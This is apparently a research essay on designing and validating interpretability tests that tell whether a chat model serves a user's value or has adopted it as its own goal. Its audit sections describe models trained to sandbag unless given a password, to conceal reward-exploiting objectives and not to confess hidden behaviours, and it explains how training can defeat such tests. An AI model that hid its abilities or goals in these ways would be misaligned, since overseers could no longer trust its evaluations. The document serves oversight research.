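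Even if a model represents a user's value and its own goal in the same form, it can still represent whose each one is. The models that Steele and colleagues studied stored belief and reality in the same form but still distinguished between them. In the emotion study, the current speaker and the other speaker had separate sets of emotion directions, though the emotions were related to one another in much the same way within each set. Researchers could therefore try to change one set without changing the other.

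The premise allows the model's actions to change when the represented value changes. If a model's goal is to serve the user, changing the represented value from vegan to meat eater should change the menu, but the model's tendency to fit the menu to the user should stay the same. A model that has adopted veganism as its own goal should keep the menu free of meat.

A goal of the model's own also has to last longer than an emotion. The model would need to pursue it through many turns, including ones that have nothing to do with animals. Sofroniew and colleagues found no convincing lasting representation of a character's emotion. They suggest that such a representation might be nonlinear, or held in the model's attention keys and values until it becomes relevant. If goals work the same way, a probe that reads a single position might find nothing until the conversation returns to food.

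## Tests that could tell a represented value from a goal

Four models could suggest the same vegetable curry to a vegan host for different reasons. One has fixed defaults, one serves the user, one has adopted her value, and one seeks her approval. To tell them apart, researchers have to make a change that would alter some of the models' suggestions but not others'. They can change the model's estimate of her values, change the user, change the model's own leanings, or give an instruction that conflicts with her value. They can also ask the model. No published experiment seems to have done any of this with a user's values, but several from 2026 come close.

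### Overwriting the user's value

The most direct test replaces the model's representation of the host's value and leaves her words as they are. Researchers record activations from a second conversation, identical except that the user loves steak, and copy the relevant part into the first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, use an edit that would suit this purpose:

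x′ = x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the activation to change and y is the activation at the same position in the other conversation. The columns of B are the directions the researchers chose, which are at right angles to one another and have length 1. The edited activation, x′, matches y along those directions and x along all the others. This edit moves the model only as far as the other conversation did, whereas adding a vector of fixed size can push it further than any real conversation would.

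Researchers should make the edit while the model reads the host's message and stop before it writes the menu. Otherwise the edit might just make words about meat more likely. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, show that a change made during reading can affect a later choice. Their models first wrote passages about two meaningless "zones" without any steering. The researchers then ran the same text through each model again, adding a vector for good or bad feeling only during the passages about one zone, and switched it off before the model chose a zone. In five of the seven models, the choice shifted towards a zone paired with good feeling and away from one paired with bad feeling, and stronger steering had larger effects.

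Berg and Kaiser measured the difference between the log probabilities of the two zone names, which can reveal a shift too small to change the choice itself. For the dinner, the same measure would be

m = log p(steak) − log p(curry)

If the edit raised the probability of steak from 0.02 to 0.40 and lowered curry's from 0.60 to 0.20, m would rise from −3.4 to 0.7. A model that serves the user or seeks her approval should show a large rise, since either goal would lead it to choose dishes based on its representation of her tastes. A model with fixed defaults or an adopted value should keep suggesting the curry.

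If the menu doesn't change, the edit may have failed. The single-layer decoder that Choi and colleagues built, for example, read the user model well but could hardly change it. To check, researchers should ask the model for a prediction, such as what the host would order in a restaurant, rather than for more advice, which depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs. If the model predicts steak and still suggests curry, the edit worked and the menu doesn't depend on her value.

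The main confound is that the model may use the same representation for the host's concern for animals and its own. If researchers overwrote that representation in a model that had adopted her value, the model would suggest steak, and they would wrongly conclude that it had only been serving her. As a check, they could ask the edited model what a vegan neighbour would order. If it predicts steak for him too, the edit was too broad, but a correct answer would not show that the model's own goal had survived.

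### A new user, or none

In the next test, researchers leave the activations unchanged and have the host's brother, who has a steak in the fridge, take over the conversation and ask for a quick supper. Suppose the usual answer to such a request is a cheese omelette. A model with fixed defaults will suggest the omelette. A model that serves the user or seeks approval will suggest the steak, and one that has adopted the sister's value will suggest something like lentils. For comparison, researchers would run the brother's request in a conversation where his sister never appeared.

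Researchers could also remove the user. After the host leaves, the model might have to order milk for an office kitchen, with no information about who will drink it. If it orders oat milk, and would have ordered cow's milk without the earlier conversation, the host's value is still guiding it. If it orders cow's milk, it may have a goal to serve users and have stopped following the host's wishes because she left, or it may have stored the fact that she was vegan without having any goal concerning users. Researchers could detect the goal to serve only when the brother arrives with wishes of his own and the model starts to follow them.

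Both versions have to take place in the same conversation, because a value that the model adopted from the host would not last beyond that conversation. But the sister's words then remain in the conversation, and the model may confuse her with her brother. The chat template, which marks each message as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, doesn't prevent this because it labels both siblings "user".

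*Mine or Yours?* (2026) has a design that could distinguish mistaking another's priority for one's own from adopting it. Two copies of a model read private cards that give them different priorities for choosing a delivery plan. One copy then gets access to the other's internal memory, and the researchers ask which priority it was originally given. Its working priority may reasonably change after it learns its partner's, but its original assignment can't, so naming the partner's priority is an error. Both cards also mention the priority of a bystander called Robin, so the researchers can check whether the copy confuses its priority specifically with its partner's or mixes up priorities in general. As a control, they can instead give it access to the memory of a copy that read the same card.

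With the two siblings, researchers could ask the model which one said they avoided animal products. If it names the brother, it has mixed them up. If it names the sister but still steers the brother towards lentils, it has probably adopted her value, though it might think she'll be eating with him. The delivery experiment can't test whether an assistant has adopted a user's value, because the cards assign each priority directly and there is no user.

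### Separate directions for the user and the model

A third test looks for one direction that represents "the user cares about animals" and another that represents "I care about animals". If researchers simply compared sentences about the user with sentences about the model, they would mostly find the difference between the two speakers. They should therefore keep the speaker fixed and vary the value:

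v_user = mean(user cares) − mean(user doesn't care)

v_own = mean(assistant cares) − mean(assistant doesn't care)

The first subtraction removes whatever the activations contain merely because the user is speaking, and the second does the same for the assistant. Researchers would then weaken each direction separately while the model plans the vegan host's dinner. Weakening v_user should change the menu if the model serves her or seeks her approval, while weakening v_own should change it if the model has adopted her value. If the model follows fixed defaults, weakening either direction should leave the menu the same.

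Two recent studies show why the subtraction is necessary. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on 720 conversations from the user's perspective and then the assistant's. They took the difference between the average activations for the two perspectives to get a "user role vector". Steering the model along this vector as it wrote requests raised a judge's rating of how much the requests sounded like a real user's from 1.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. Steering the opposite way lowered the rating to 1.05.

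The vector makes the model talk like a user, which is different from representing the user it is talking to. It also captures users in general. When Jeong and colleagues gave the model a profile of a particular person's writing style, strong steering reduced the model's overall similarity to that person from 3.49 to 3.20. A direction for one host's concern for animals would have to preserve the individual details that this vector obscures.

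Li and colleagues isolated the speaker more strictly by putting the same neutral text in an assistant message, a user message and a system message, so that only the formatting around it differed. In 13 of 25 open-weight models, the activations set the assistant's version apart from the other two, a difference they call a self-index. When asked who had written the text, seven of those 13 models also recognised their own messages, and none of the other 12 did. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the text was in an assistant message and at most 0.07 otherwise.

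They then used the copying edit on eight directions in each layer. Giving an assistant message the user's values along these directions reduced the rate of "you" to at most 0.07 in all seven setups they tried. The reverse edit made the models claim the user's message as their own, although its effect varied from 9% to 126% of the original gap. The edits also affected a guessing game with no questions about authorship. In the game, the writer of one message announced that they would choose the secret number, and changing the mark on that message could change which role the model took.

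The self-index depends partly on formatting. The template for Qwen3.8-27B adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages, and when the model answered without reasoning, removing that block lowered the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10. More importantly, the mark shows who wrote a message but not who holds which values. Researchers could still use the same method to build both value directions from one sentence, such as "I try to spare animals", by placing it first in a user message and then in an assistant message. They could also edit the mark on the host's sentence so that the model treated the sentence as its own, then check whether the model offered her brother lentils.

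Even well-built directions may be hard to steer separately. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compares directions for pain built from first-person sentences with ones built from matching third-person sentences. Their cosine similarity was between 0.63 and 0.73 in three models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. With a similarity of 0.73, moving the activations one unit along the first direction also moves them 0.73 units along the second. Researchers can remove the overlap:

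v_own′ = v_own − (v_own · v_user / |v_user|²) v_user

At these similarities, between 68% and 78% of the vector's length would remain. But the part researchers removed might have been the part that affected the menu. If steering along v_own′ did nothing, they couldn't tell whether the model had no goal of its own or they had subtracted it.

Scores on the pain directions depended on whose pain a sentence described. First-person sentences about pain scored about twice as high as third-person ones on the first-person direction, and the score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. For sentences without pain, the AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.63, so the pronoun explains only a small part of the difference. This is encouraging for the test, although a first-person sentence is not necessarily about the model.

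Berg and Kaiser found less separation. Their hidden vector affected the model's choice about as much when the passages described another person's visit to the zone. It also affected the model's predictions about someone who had never been to either zone. The models apparently treated the feeling as a property of the place that would attract anyone. A "care about animals" vector could similarly make animal-free food look good in general. The menu would then change whether the model was serving the host or pursuing a goal of its own.

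The same doubt applies to directions that researchers derive from a model's choices. Gilg and colleagues steered six other characters with the preference vector they had found for the default assistant. On average, the chance that a character chose a given task went from about 5% to 95%, even though some of the characters had very different preferences. If one vector can steer both an assistant and a villain, v_own might represent whatever the current character favours, including what it favours on the host's behalf.

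### Setting the value against an instruction

None of these tests separates a model that serves the host from one that seeks her approval, because both follow what she likes. Separating them requires a case where her value conflicts with something she would be pleased to hear, such as the wine clarified with a fish product. Suppose she asks a restaurant's chatbot what temperature to serve the wine at, and the restaurant has told the chatbot to answer only the question asked. Only a model that serves her or has adopted her value should still warn her about the fish product.

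Obedience can confound this test, because a model with the goal of serving the host can still put the restaurant's instruction first and so look like a model with fixed defaults. Researchers should therefore repeat the test without the instruction. If the model gives the warning only then, it had put the instruction ahead of the host's value.

To find out what determines the model's answer, researchers could start from a run in which it gives the warning and replace one representation at a time: the user's value, the model's own concern for animals, or the restaurant's instruction. If replacing the user's value removes the warning, the model was probably serving her. If only replacing the model's own concern removes the warning, the model has probably adopted her value. This test relies on the same separate directions as the previous one, so it has the same problems.

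*How Language Models Choose Sides* reports the nearest experiment. Its benchmark has 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in bulleted lists or in numbered lists, with one instruction in the system prompt and the other from the user. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in 10% of conflicts. The researchers also put both instructions in the user's message, to measure how likely the model was to follow each one when their source was the same. Llama was 29 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction from the system prompt than this comparison predicted. A test of values would need the same control, since a model might warn about fish only because warnings are common in its training text.

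A probe predicted with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 which of two conflicting instructions Llama would follow. A predictor given only which instructions were in conflict, how they were worded and which came from the system reached 0.80, so the probe closed about 85% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. Steering at layer 12 along the average of four probes raised the share of usable answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%.

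The steering worked on one model and four kinds of formatting conflict, and it had little effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. A larger limitation is that the probe detects which side will win, not why. A model that warns the host for her sake and one that warns her for the sake of fish would both be about to override the restaurant, so the probe could give the same reading for both.

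### Which models each test separates

The table assumes that each test works as intended. The last row lists the pairs of models that a test can't tell apart.

| Model | Overwriting: the host now loves steak | New user: her brother wants supper | Separate directions: which one changes the menu | Conflict: the wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defaults | Curry | Omelette | Neither | Gives the temperature |
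| Goal to serve the user | Steak | Steak | The user's | Warns her |
| Adopted value | Curry | Lentils | The model's own | Warns her |
| Approval | Steak | Steak | The user's | Gives the temperature, with praise |
| Pairs left together | Defaults and adopted value; serving and approval | Serving and approval | Serving and approval | Serving and adopted value; defaults and approval |

I count the conflict test as not separating defaults from approval, because a model could praise every wine out of habit. Under these predictions, no single test separates all six pairs, but the conflict test combined with any one of the others does.

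The choice of which test to pair with overwriting matters when the predictions fail. If a model uses one representation for the host's concern and its own, overwriting will make an adopted value look like a goal to serve her. The conflict test won't correct this mistake because both models give the warning, but the new-user test would, since it doesn't change the activations. The new-user test can make the opposite mistake, because a model that confuses the siblings may appear to have adopted the sister's value. Overwriting is less prone to that error because only one user is present. Agreement between overwriting and the new-user test would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between overwriting and separate directions, which could both fail because of the same overlap.

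### Asking the model

Researchers could also ask the model, in a conversation with each sibling, whether it would avoid recommending meat to someone who didn't mind eating it. A model that has adopted the host's value should answer yes to both, and one that serves the user should tell both that it would follow their wishes. One that seeks approval would probably tell the vegan that it cares about animals and tell her brother that it doesn't mind. A model with fixed defaults might give any answer, because it may not be able to describe those defaults.

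A model's answers about itself may depend on formatting. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, asked eight chat models with up to 9 billion parameters about themselves, with and without the chat template. With the template, 53% of the answers contained a disclaimer, such as saying that an AI has no feelings, and 1% claimed some kind of experience. Without it, the figures were 36% and 15%. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the difference can't come from a change in what the models had learned. If a model tells the host that it has no preferences about animals, it may only be answering in the style that the template brings out.

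Maczan also found a direction for this style. Across three models, adding it raised the average disclaimer rate from 54% to 77%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 40%. The control was less clear in Qwen, where subtracting the direction lowered the rate by 10 percentage points but a random vector of the same size lowered it by 25. The results for Llama and Gemma are more convincing, but they concern how a model talks about itself. Neither the template nor the vector shows whether the model's disclaimers are true.

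Asking a model about its state changes its activations, which makes it harder to compare them with the answer. Martorell and Bianchi read their probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity before and after asking a model to rate the state in question. Asking for a rating shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous answer shifted it just as much, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings.

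The model's ratings matched its state after the question better than its state before it. Where there was a clear positive association, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question and only 2.0% when read before. The model's answer is therefore poor evidence of the state that guided its earlier choices. Steering along the probes changed the ratings as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state, which suggests that the ratings have some basis in the model's internal states. But a rating was most strongly associated with the probe for its own state in only nine of the 32 combinations, so asking about happiness might partly measure interest.

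These were moods, and a goal might be easier or harder to report. A test on values should take the internal reading before anyone mentions the model's preferences. It should also ask the model to predict something checkable, such as which of two suppers it would suggest to the brother, and then have him ask. A correct prediction would show that the model can anticipate its own conduct, but not why it acts that way, since a model that serves him and one that seeks his approval would both correctly predict that they would suggest the steak.

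### Agents with known goals

Goals are easier to find in small agents, because researchers often know what the agent is trying to reach. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) studies an agent that receives a goal as an input and learns by trial and error to reach it. The agent headed for the nearest region whose internal representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. The researchers then changed the agent's representation of one patch of its environment to match the goal's. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch and often detoured there on its way to the real goal.

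This overwriting test succeeded, but it changed the agent's map, not its goal. The agent went to the patch because it represented the patch as being like the goal. Researchers could tell the two apart because this agent receives its goal and its surroundings as separate inputs. In a chat model, the host's value, the brother's wishes and any goal of the model's own all end up in the same residual stream.

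A plan is easier to decode than a goal. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers used probes to read which box a trained agent planned to push to which target. In some cases the agent first planned to send two boxes to the same target, then changed the plan and sent one of them elsewhere. Its goal of getting the boxes onto targets presumably stayed the same. If researchers decode "no meat" from a chat model that is planning the host's dinner, they may likewise have found a step in a plan rather than a goal. The model's goal could be to help the host, to protect animals or to win her approval.

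*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts GPT-OSS-20B in a grid where it has to reach a goal square. The researchers decode the model's map of the grid from its activations and judge its moves against both that map and the real grid. An agent that misses the goal may still be pursuing it with a faulty map. The vegan host's menus need the same check, because a model that suggests a jelly made with gelatine may not care about animals, or may not know where gelatine comes from.

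None of these agents has to represent anyone else's goal. A closer parallel would be an agent that watches a partner collect blue blocks but has its own target, such as red ones. Researchers could train one version to fetch blocks for the partner and another to pursue blue blocks as its own goal, then replace the partner with one who collects green ones.

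## How such a test would be validated

Researchers can check a reading of a user's age by asking her, and a reading of what the model has inferred about her by looking at its answers. Goals are harder to check. When a chatbot suggests a vegetable curry to a vegan host, nobody already knows whether it is serving her or has adopted her value as its own, so a test meant to distinguish the two could be wrong every time without anyone noticing.

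To validate such a test, researchers need models whose goals they already know because they trained them in. These are a kind of model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known property, much as biologists breed mice with a known gene. If the test correctly identified the goals of many such models, it would deserve some trust on a model whose goal is unknown.

### Building models with known goals

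The set needs at least three groups of models: some that serve whichever user is present, some that hold the vegan host's value as their own, and controls that do neither. They should all behave alike in the conversations the testers see. Otherwise, a test could succeed using only what the models say.

One way to build these models starts with several thousand conversations in which a user asks for a dinner menu. Half of the users are vegan and half like meat. For each conversation, researchers write two menus with prices, one with meat and one without, and the meat menu is the cheaper one in half of the conversations. They then train every model on the same conversations and menus with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. The groups of models differ only in which menu is marked as preferred.

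| User | Cheaper menu | Model that serves the user | Model with the adopted value | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Without meat | Without meat | Without meat | Without meat |
| Vegan | With meat | Without meat | Without meat | With meat |
| Likes meat | Without meat | With meat | Without meat | Without meat |
| Likes meat | With meat | With meat | Without meat | With meat |

The controls learn to pick the cheaper menu, which has nothing to do with the user's values or with animals. In the first row, all three groups suggest the same menu, so the testers should receive only conversations of that kind. The groups might still differ in tone or length, and researchers can check this by training a text classifier to identify the group from the replies. If the classifier beats chance, the models need to be matched more closely.

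A similar design has worked for simpler behaviours. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to show biases when answering medical questions, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. For each bias, they wrote 1,500 training questions that mentioned the relevant group and 500 that didn't, and rewarded the biased answer only in the first set. Including the second set helped the models learn to show the bias only when it applied.

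Researchers then have to check that each model learned the intended rule. They could ask each one for help with purchases that never came up in training, such as shoes. A model with the adopted value should avoid leather even for a user who doesn't mind it, while a control model should pick the cheaper pair.

A model that suggests meatless menus to everyone might also have learned a false belief, such as that people who say they like meat would really rather have vegetables. It would then be serving its users, but badly. To rule this out, researchers could use the same check as for overwriting and ask the model what such a user would order in a restaurant. These checks rely on behaviour, so researchers can know even a planted goal only as well as the model's behaviour across many situations can show it.

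The whole procedure should be repeated with other values, such as privacy or family tradition. Otherwise a tool that had only learned to detect animals could pass.

### Running the test blind

One team should train the models and another should test them. The testers receive the models under random names, without knowing how many belong to each group.

Researchers should write down what each result would mean before they run the tests. For example, overwriting the host's value should change the menu only in models that serve the user. They should also choose in advance which layers to edit, how strong the edit will be, and how large a change counts as an effect. With the five tests from the previous section and many possible settings, a team could easily try 100 combinations, and about five would look significant at the usual 5% level even if there were no real effect.

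Testers using the internal tools should also be compared with two other groups. One group should see only the text of the conversations. Their score sets the text floor, and it should be at chance if the matching worked. The other group should be able to talk to the models but not see their activations. This group may do very well, because a tester who thinks to pose as the host's meat-eating brother will soon notice if the model keeps suggesting lentils. If this group identifies 95% of the models correctly, the internal tools can improve on that by at most five percentage points.

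Internal tools would matter more where nobody can stage the revealing situation, perhaps because it is too rare or too dangerous. To imitate this, the testers with internal tools should also do a round using only recorded conversations of the first kind in the table. They could read and edit the activations, but they couldn't introduce a brother into the conversation. They would have to predict what each model will suggest when he arrives.

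Finally, the test should work on a model family that played no part in its development. Gilg and colleagues' steering worked on Gemma but had no comparable effect on a much larger Qwen model. Researchers who developed a test on Gemma alone could wrongly conclude that it works on other models.

### Blind audits

Nobody seems to have built this set, but researchers have run blind audits of models with other planted properties. In 2025 a team led by Samuel Marks at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the way training rewards answers, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blinded teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

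A later audit included benign models and went much worse. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners to detect sandbagging, which means hiding one's true abilities in an evaluation. One team trained three benign models and two that were meant to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to find the sandbaggers. To win outright, it had to give every sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and every benign model at most 50%, with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

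After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting and probing for deception, the second team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly labeled all three benign models as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

The benign models were hard to identify as benign because the first team had given some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which set off the deception probes. The controls in the dinner experiment need similarly harmless habits. For example, some could favor stories about animals without this affecting their menus.

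By adding the password to the prompt, Taylor and colleagues could also demonstrate that a sandbagger had the ability it was hiding. A study of goals would lack this check, because no password makes a model reveal its goal.

### Internal tools against questioning

*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with a language model so the audits could be repeated many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. An investigator model questioned each one, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses at the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

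Ordinary questioning alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as a chat. The five tools that used the model's internals helped much less. The table shows their average effect compared with ordinary questioning.

| How the model learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
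|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Copying evasive answers | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Copying evasive answers | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Training that also penalised confessions | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Training that also penalised confessions | −3.8 points |

Internal tools therefore clearly beat ordinary questioning in one of the four kinds of model, and never beat the best questioning. They can also mislead an investigator. Steering the models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

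One of the planted behaviours resembles an adopted value. The model strongly favours animal welfare and withholds information from users who might harm animals. Because ordinary questioning revealed this in 60 of 64 runs, the result provides little evidence about models that behave alike in conversation.

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often a tool would report one in a model that has none. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model with no planted behaviour still gives a made-up goal when an auditor asks for one under the prompt used, though the goals tend to change from one answer to the next. An investigator that always had to name a hidden behaviour would be wrong about every control model, since controls have none.

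*Pando* (2026) tested 720 models with known decision rules, such as when to buy a car. Some explained their decisions truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, questioning did at least as well as every internal method. In Wang and colleagues' medical audits of 163 models, questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. All three internal tools helped uncover the racial bias, but honesty steering made the age bias harder to find.

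### A planted belief about the user

The closest precedent for a user model comes from Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained some versions of Gemma 2 to answer as if every user were a woman and others as if every user were a man, and trained both to deny knowing the user's gender. The training set had 500 questions on subjects such as health and lifestyle, where gender affects the answer, plus examples of denials. On new questions, the models used the gender they were trained to assume about as well as a model without this training that was told the gender in the prompt.

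A smaller language model then had to guess the gender. When it saw only a question designed to extract the secret and the secret-keeping model's evasive reply, it had little evidence. The most effective methods made the secret-keeping model continue a text, for example by starting its answer with "My secret is:", and raised the smaller model's success rate above 90%. Reading the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without using its information about the user, in which case that information may not be present in the activations.

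The internal tools were also applied to the original Gemma, without the added training, and their output didn't help the guesser. The improvement therefore came from something the training had added and not from the wording of the questions. A test for goals needs the same comparison with the original model.

Later tools did better. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained an activation decoder on a wide range of questions and tested it on these models and on two other kinds of secret. It beat the earlier internal tools on all three secrets, and matched or beat the best questioning on two. Those two must include gender, because the decoder reached 59% on the coded instruction, where the best questioning reached over 90%. In *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), the decoder did best of the internal tools when the user asked directly about their own attributes, and a method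 that looks up similar stored activations did best on everyday questions.

However, Karvonen and colleagues asked their decoder which gender was "most likely being referred to", without mentioning the user. Its answer could have come from female content in the activations, as with the steering vectors for gender. The planted fact is also unusual for a user model because it is a fixed belief about all users, learned in training, whereas the host's chatbot has to infer her values from what she writes. To validate a test of goals, researchers would also need a model with a goal of its own, since the planted fact is only a belief.

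### How many models would be enough?

When a problem is rare, even an accurate test can give mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have adopted a user's value as their own, and a test detects 90% of them (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). The test would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

| | Adopted a value | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
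| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms are correct, or 32%. When the test raises no alarm, it is correct for 855 of 860 models, or 99%, but 95% of all the models are unaffected anyway. For 90% of alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, the test could raise only five false alarms among the 950 unaffected models, a rate of about 0.5%.

A second test with the same accuracy would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. Applied to the 140 alarms, it would confirm about 40 of the 45 correct alarms and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so roughly 81% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But two tests that depend on the same directions, such as the overwriting and separate-directions tests, could make the same mistakes.

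Small validation sets can't establish low error rates. Suppose a test raises no false alarm on 20 controls. If its true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So at 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%. That would mean about 132 false alarms among the 950 unaffected models. Even if the test caught all 50 affected models, only 27% of its alarms would be correct.

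Researchers would need to test 59 controls without a false alarm to bring the upper limit on the false-alarm rate down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. The sandbagging contest had three benign models, so even a perfect result would have left the upper limit at 63%. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including five from a practice round, were too few to estimate error rates.

These calculations assume that the controls are independent. Twenty copies of one model with slightly different training might all fool a test for the same reason, and questioning the same model 16 times, as in *AuditBench*, doesn't provide 16 independent controls. The controls should therefore come from several model families and training methods.

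### Are planted goals too easy to find?

The brief, single-subject training that researchers use to plant a goal can leave traces that ordinary training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 model organisms with those of their original versions on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. The difference often revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An investigator with this information identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as one that could only question the model.

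In the dinner experiment, all groups train on the same menus, so a trace of food wouldn't distinguish them. A trace of vegetables might, because the models with the adopted value are rewarded for meatless menus every time and the others only half the time. Testers shouldn't receive the original model for comparison. The training should also include plenty of unrelated text, because adding it removed most of the traces in the study. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues used no unrelated conversations for two of their secrets, and the internal tools looked unrealistically good on one of them, so they had to add some.

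Unrelated text has costs of its own. Wang and colleagues found that it made their models' written reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the models picked up its style. They recommend averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_trained

For one model with an age bias, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 did not weaken the bias, and moved the model's medical accuracy and style of reasoning back towards the original model's.

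Even a carefully planted goal may be simpler than one that emerges from months of varied training, and the emergent goal could be spread more widely through the network. The test's result also depends heavily on how researchers plant the goal. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest kind of model and 22.2% for the hardest, although both kinds were given the same 14 behaviours. Passing therefore validates a test only for goals that arise in similar ways. Failure is more informative, because there is little reason to expect a test that can't find a simple planted goal to find a subtler one.

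### Edits that create their own effect

Overwriting the user's value can change the menu through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, which could mislead a test of goals. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how this happens.

Suppose a model has two activations. The first is 0 for the vegan host and 1 for a steak lover, but no later layer reads it. The second would make the model suggest steak if it rose, but it is 0 for both users. The model therefore suggests the same menu to everyone. Researchers now copy the steak lover's activations into the vegan's conversation, but only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The vegan's activations are (0, 0) and the steak lover's are (1, 0), so the edit gives

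(0, 0) + [(1, 0) · v] v = (0.5, 0.5)

The second activation is now higher than in either conversation, so the model may suggest steak. The researchers would then conclude that the model serves its users, even though it ignores them. Keeping the edit small doesn't prevent this mistake, because this edit changes the activations by less than they differ between the two conversations.

Copying the whole vector would give (1, 0) and leave the menu unchanged, so comparing the two edits can expose the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites such a comparison by Makelov and colleagues, on a task where a model has to name the person who receives something. Editing one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the layer's whole activation increased it by 8%.

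The comparison isn't conclusive. Editing along a direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at the same place. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful. Makelov and colleagues consider edits to the residual stream less prone to the illusion than edits inside an MLP layer.

The controls can also be used to check the edit. They pick the cheaper menu whatever the user values, so overwriting her value should not change their choice. If it does, the edit itself is creating the effect, and those results would count as false alarms in a blind test.

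### Training a model to pass

A test may stop working once developers use it in training. *AuditBench* gives an example in which the test is simply to ask the model about its hidden behaviour. Before their final training, many of the models readily described this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained them on prompts that had drawn out these disclosures, rewarding evasive answers. The models disclosed the behaviour much less often afterwards but still had it. If developers rewarded a model for a reassuring result on an internal test, the training might similarly change the result without removing the goal.

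Developers could avoid this by keeping the test out of training and using it only to examine finished models. Researchers could also add to the validation set models trained to pass the test while keeping their planted goals, to find out how much training it takes to defeat the test.

Developers who test only finished models still face this problem if they retrain whenever the test flags one. Suppose their training always produces a model with an adopted value, and the test misses 10% of such models. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one model passes within seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The developers would then release a model with the same fault as the ones they rejected. They should report how many attempts they made and confirm the result with a second test that they didn't use to choose the model.
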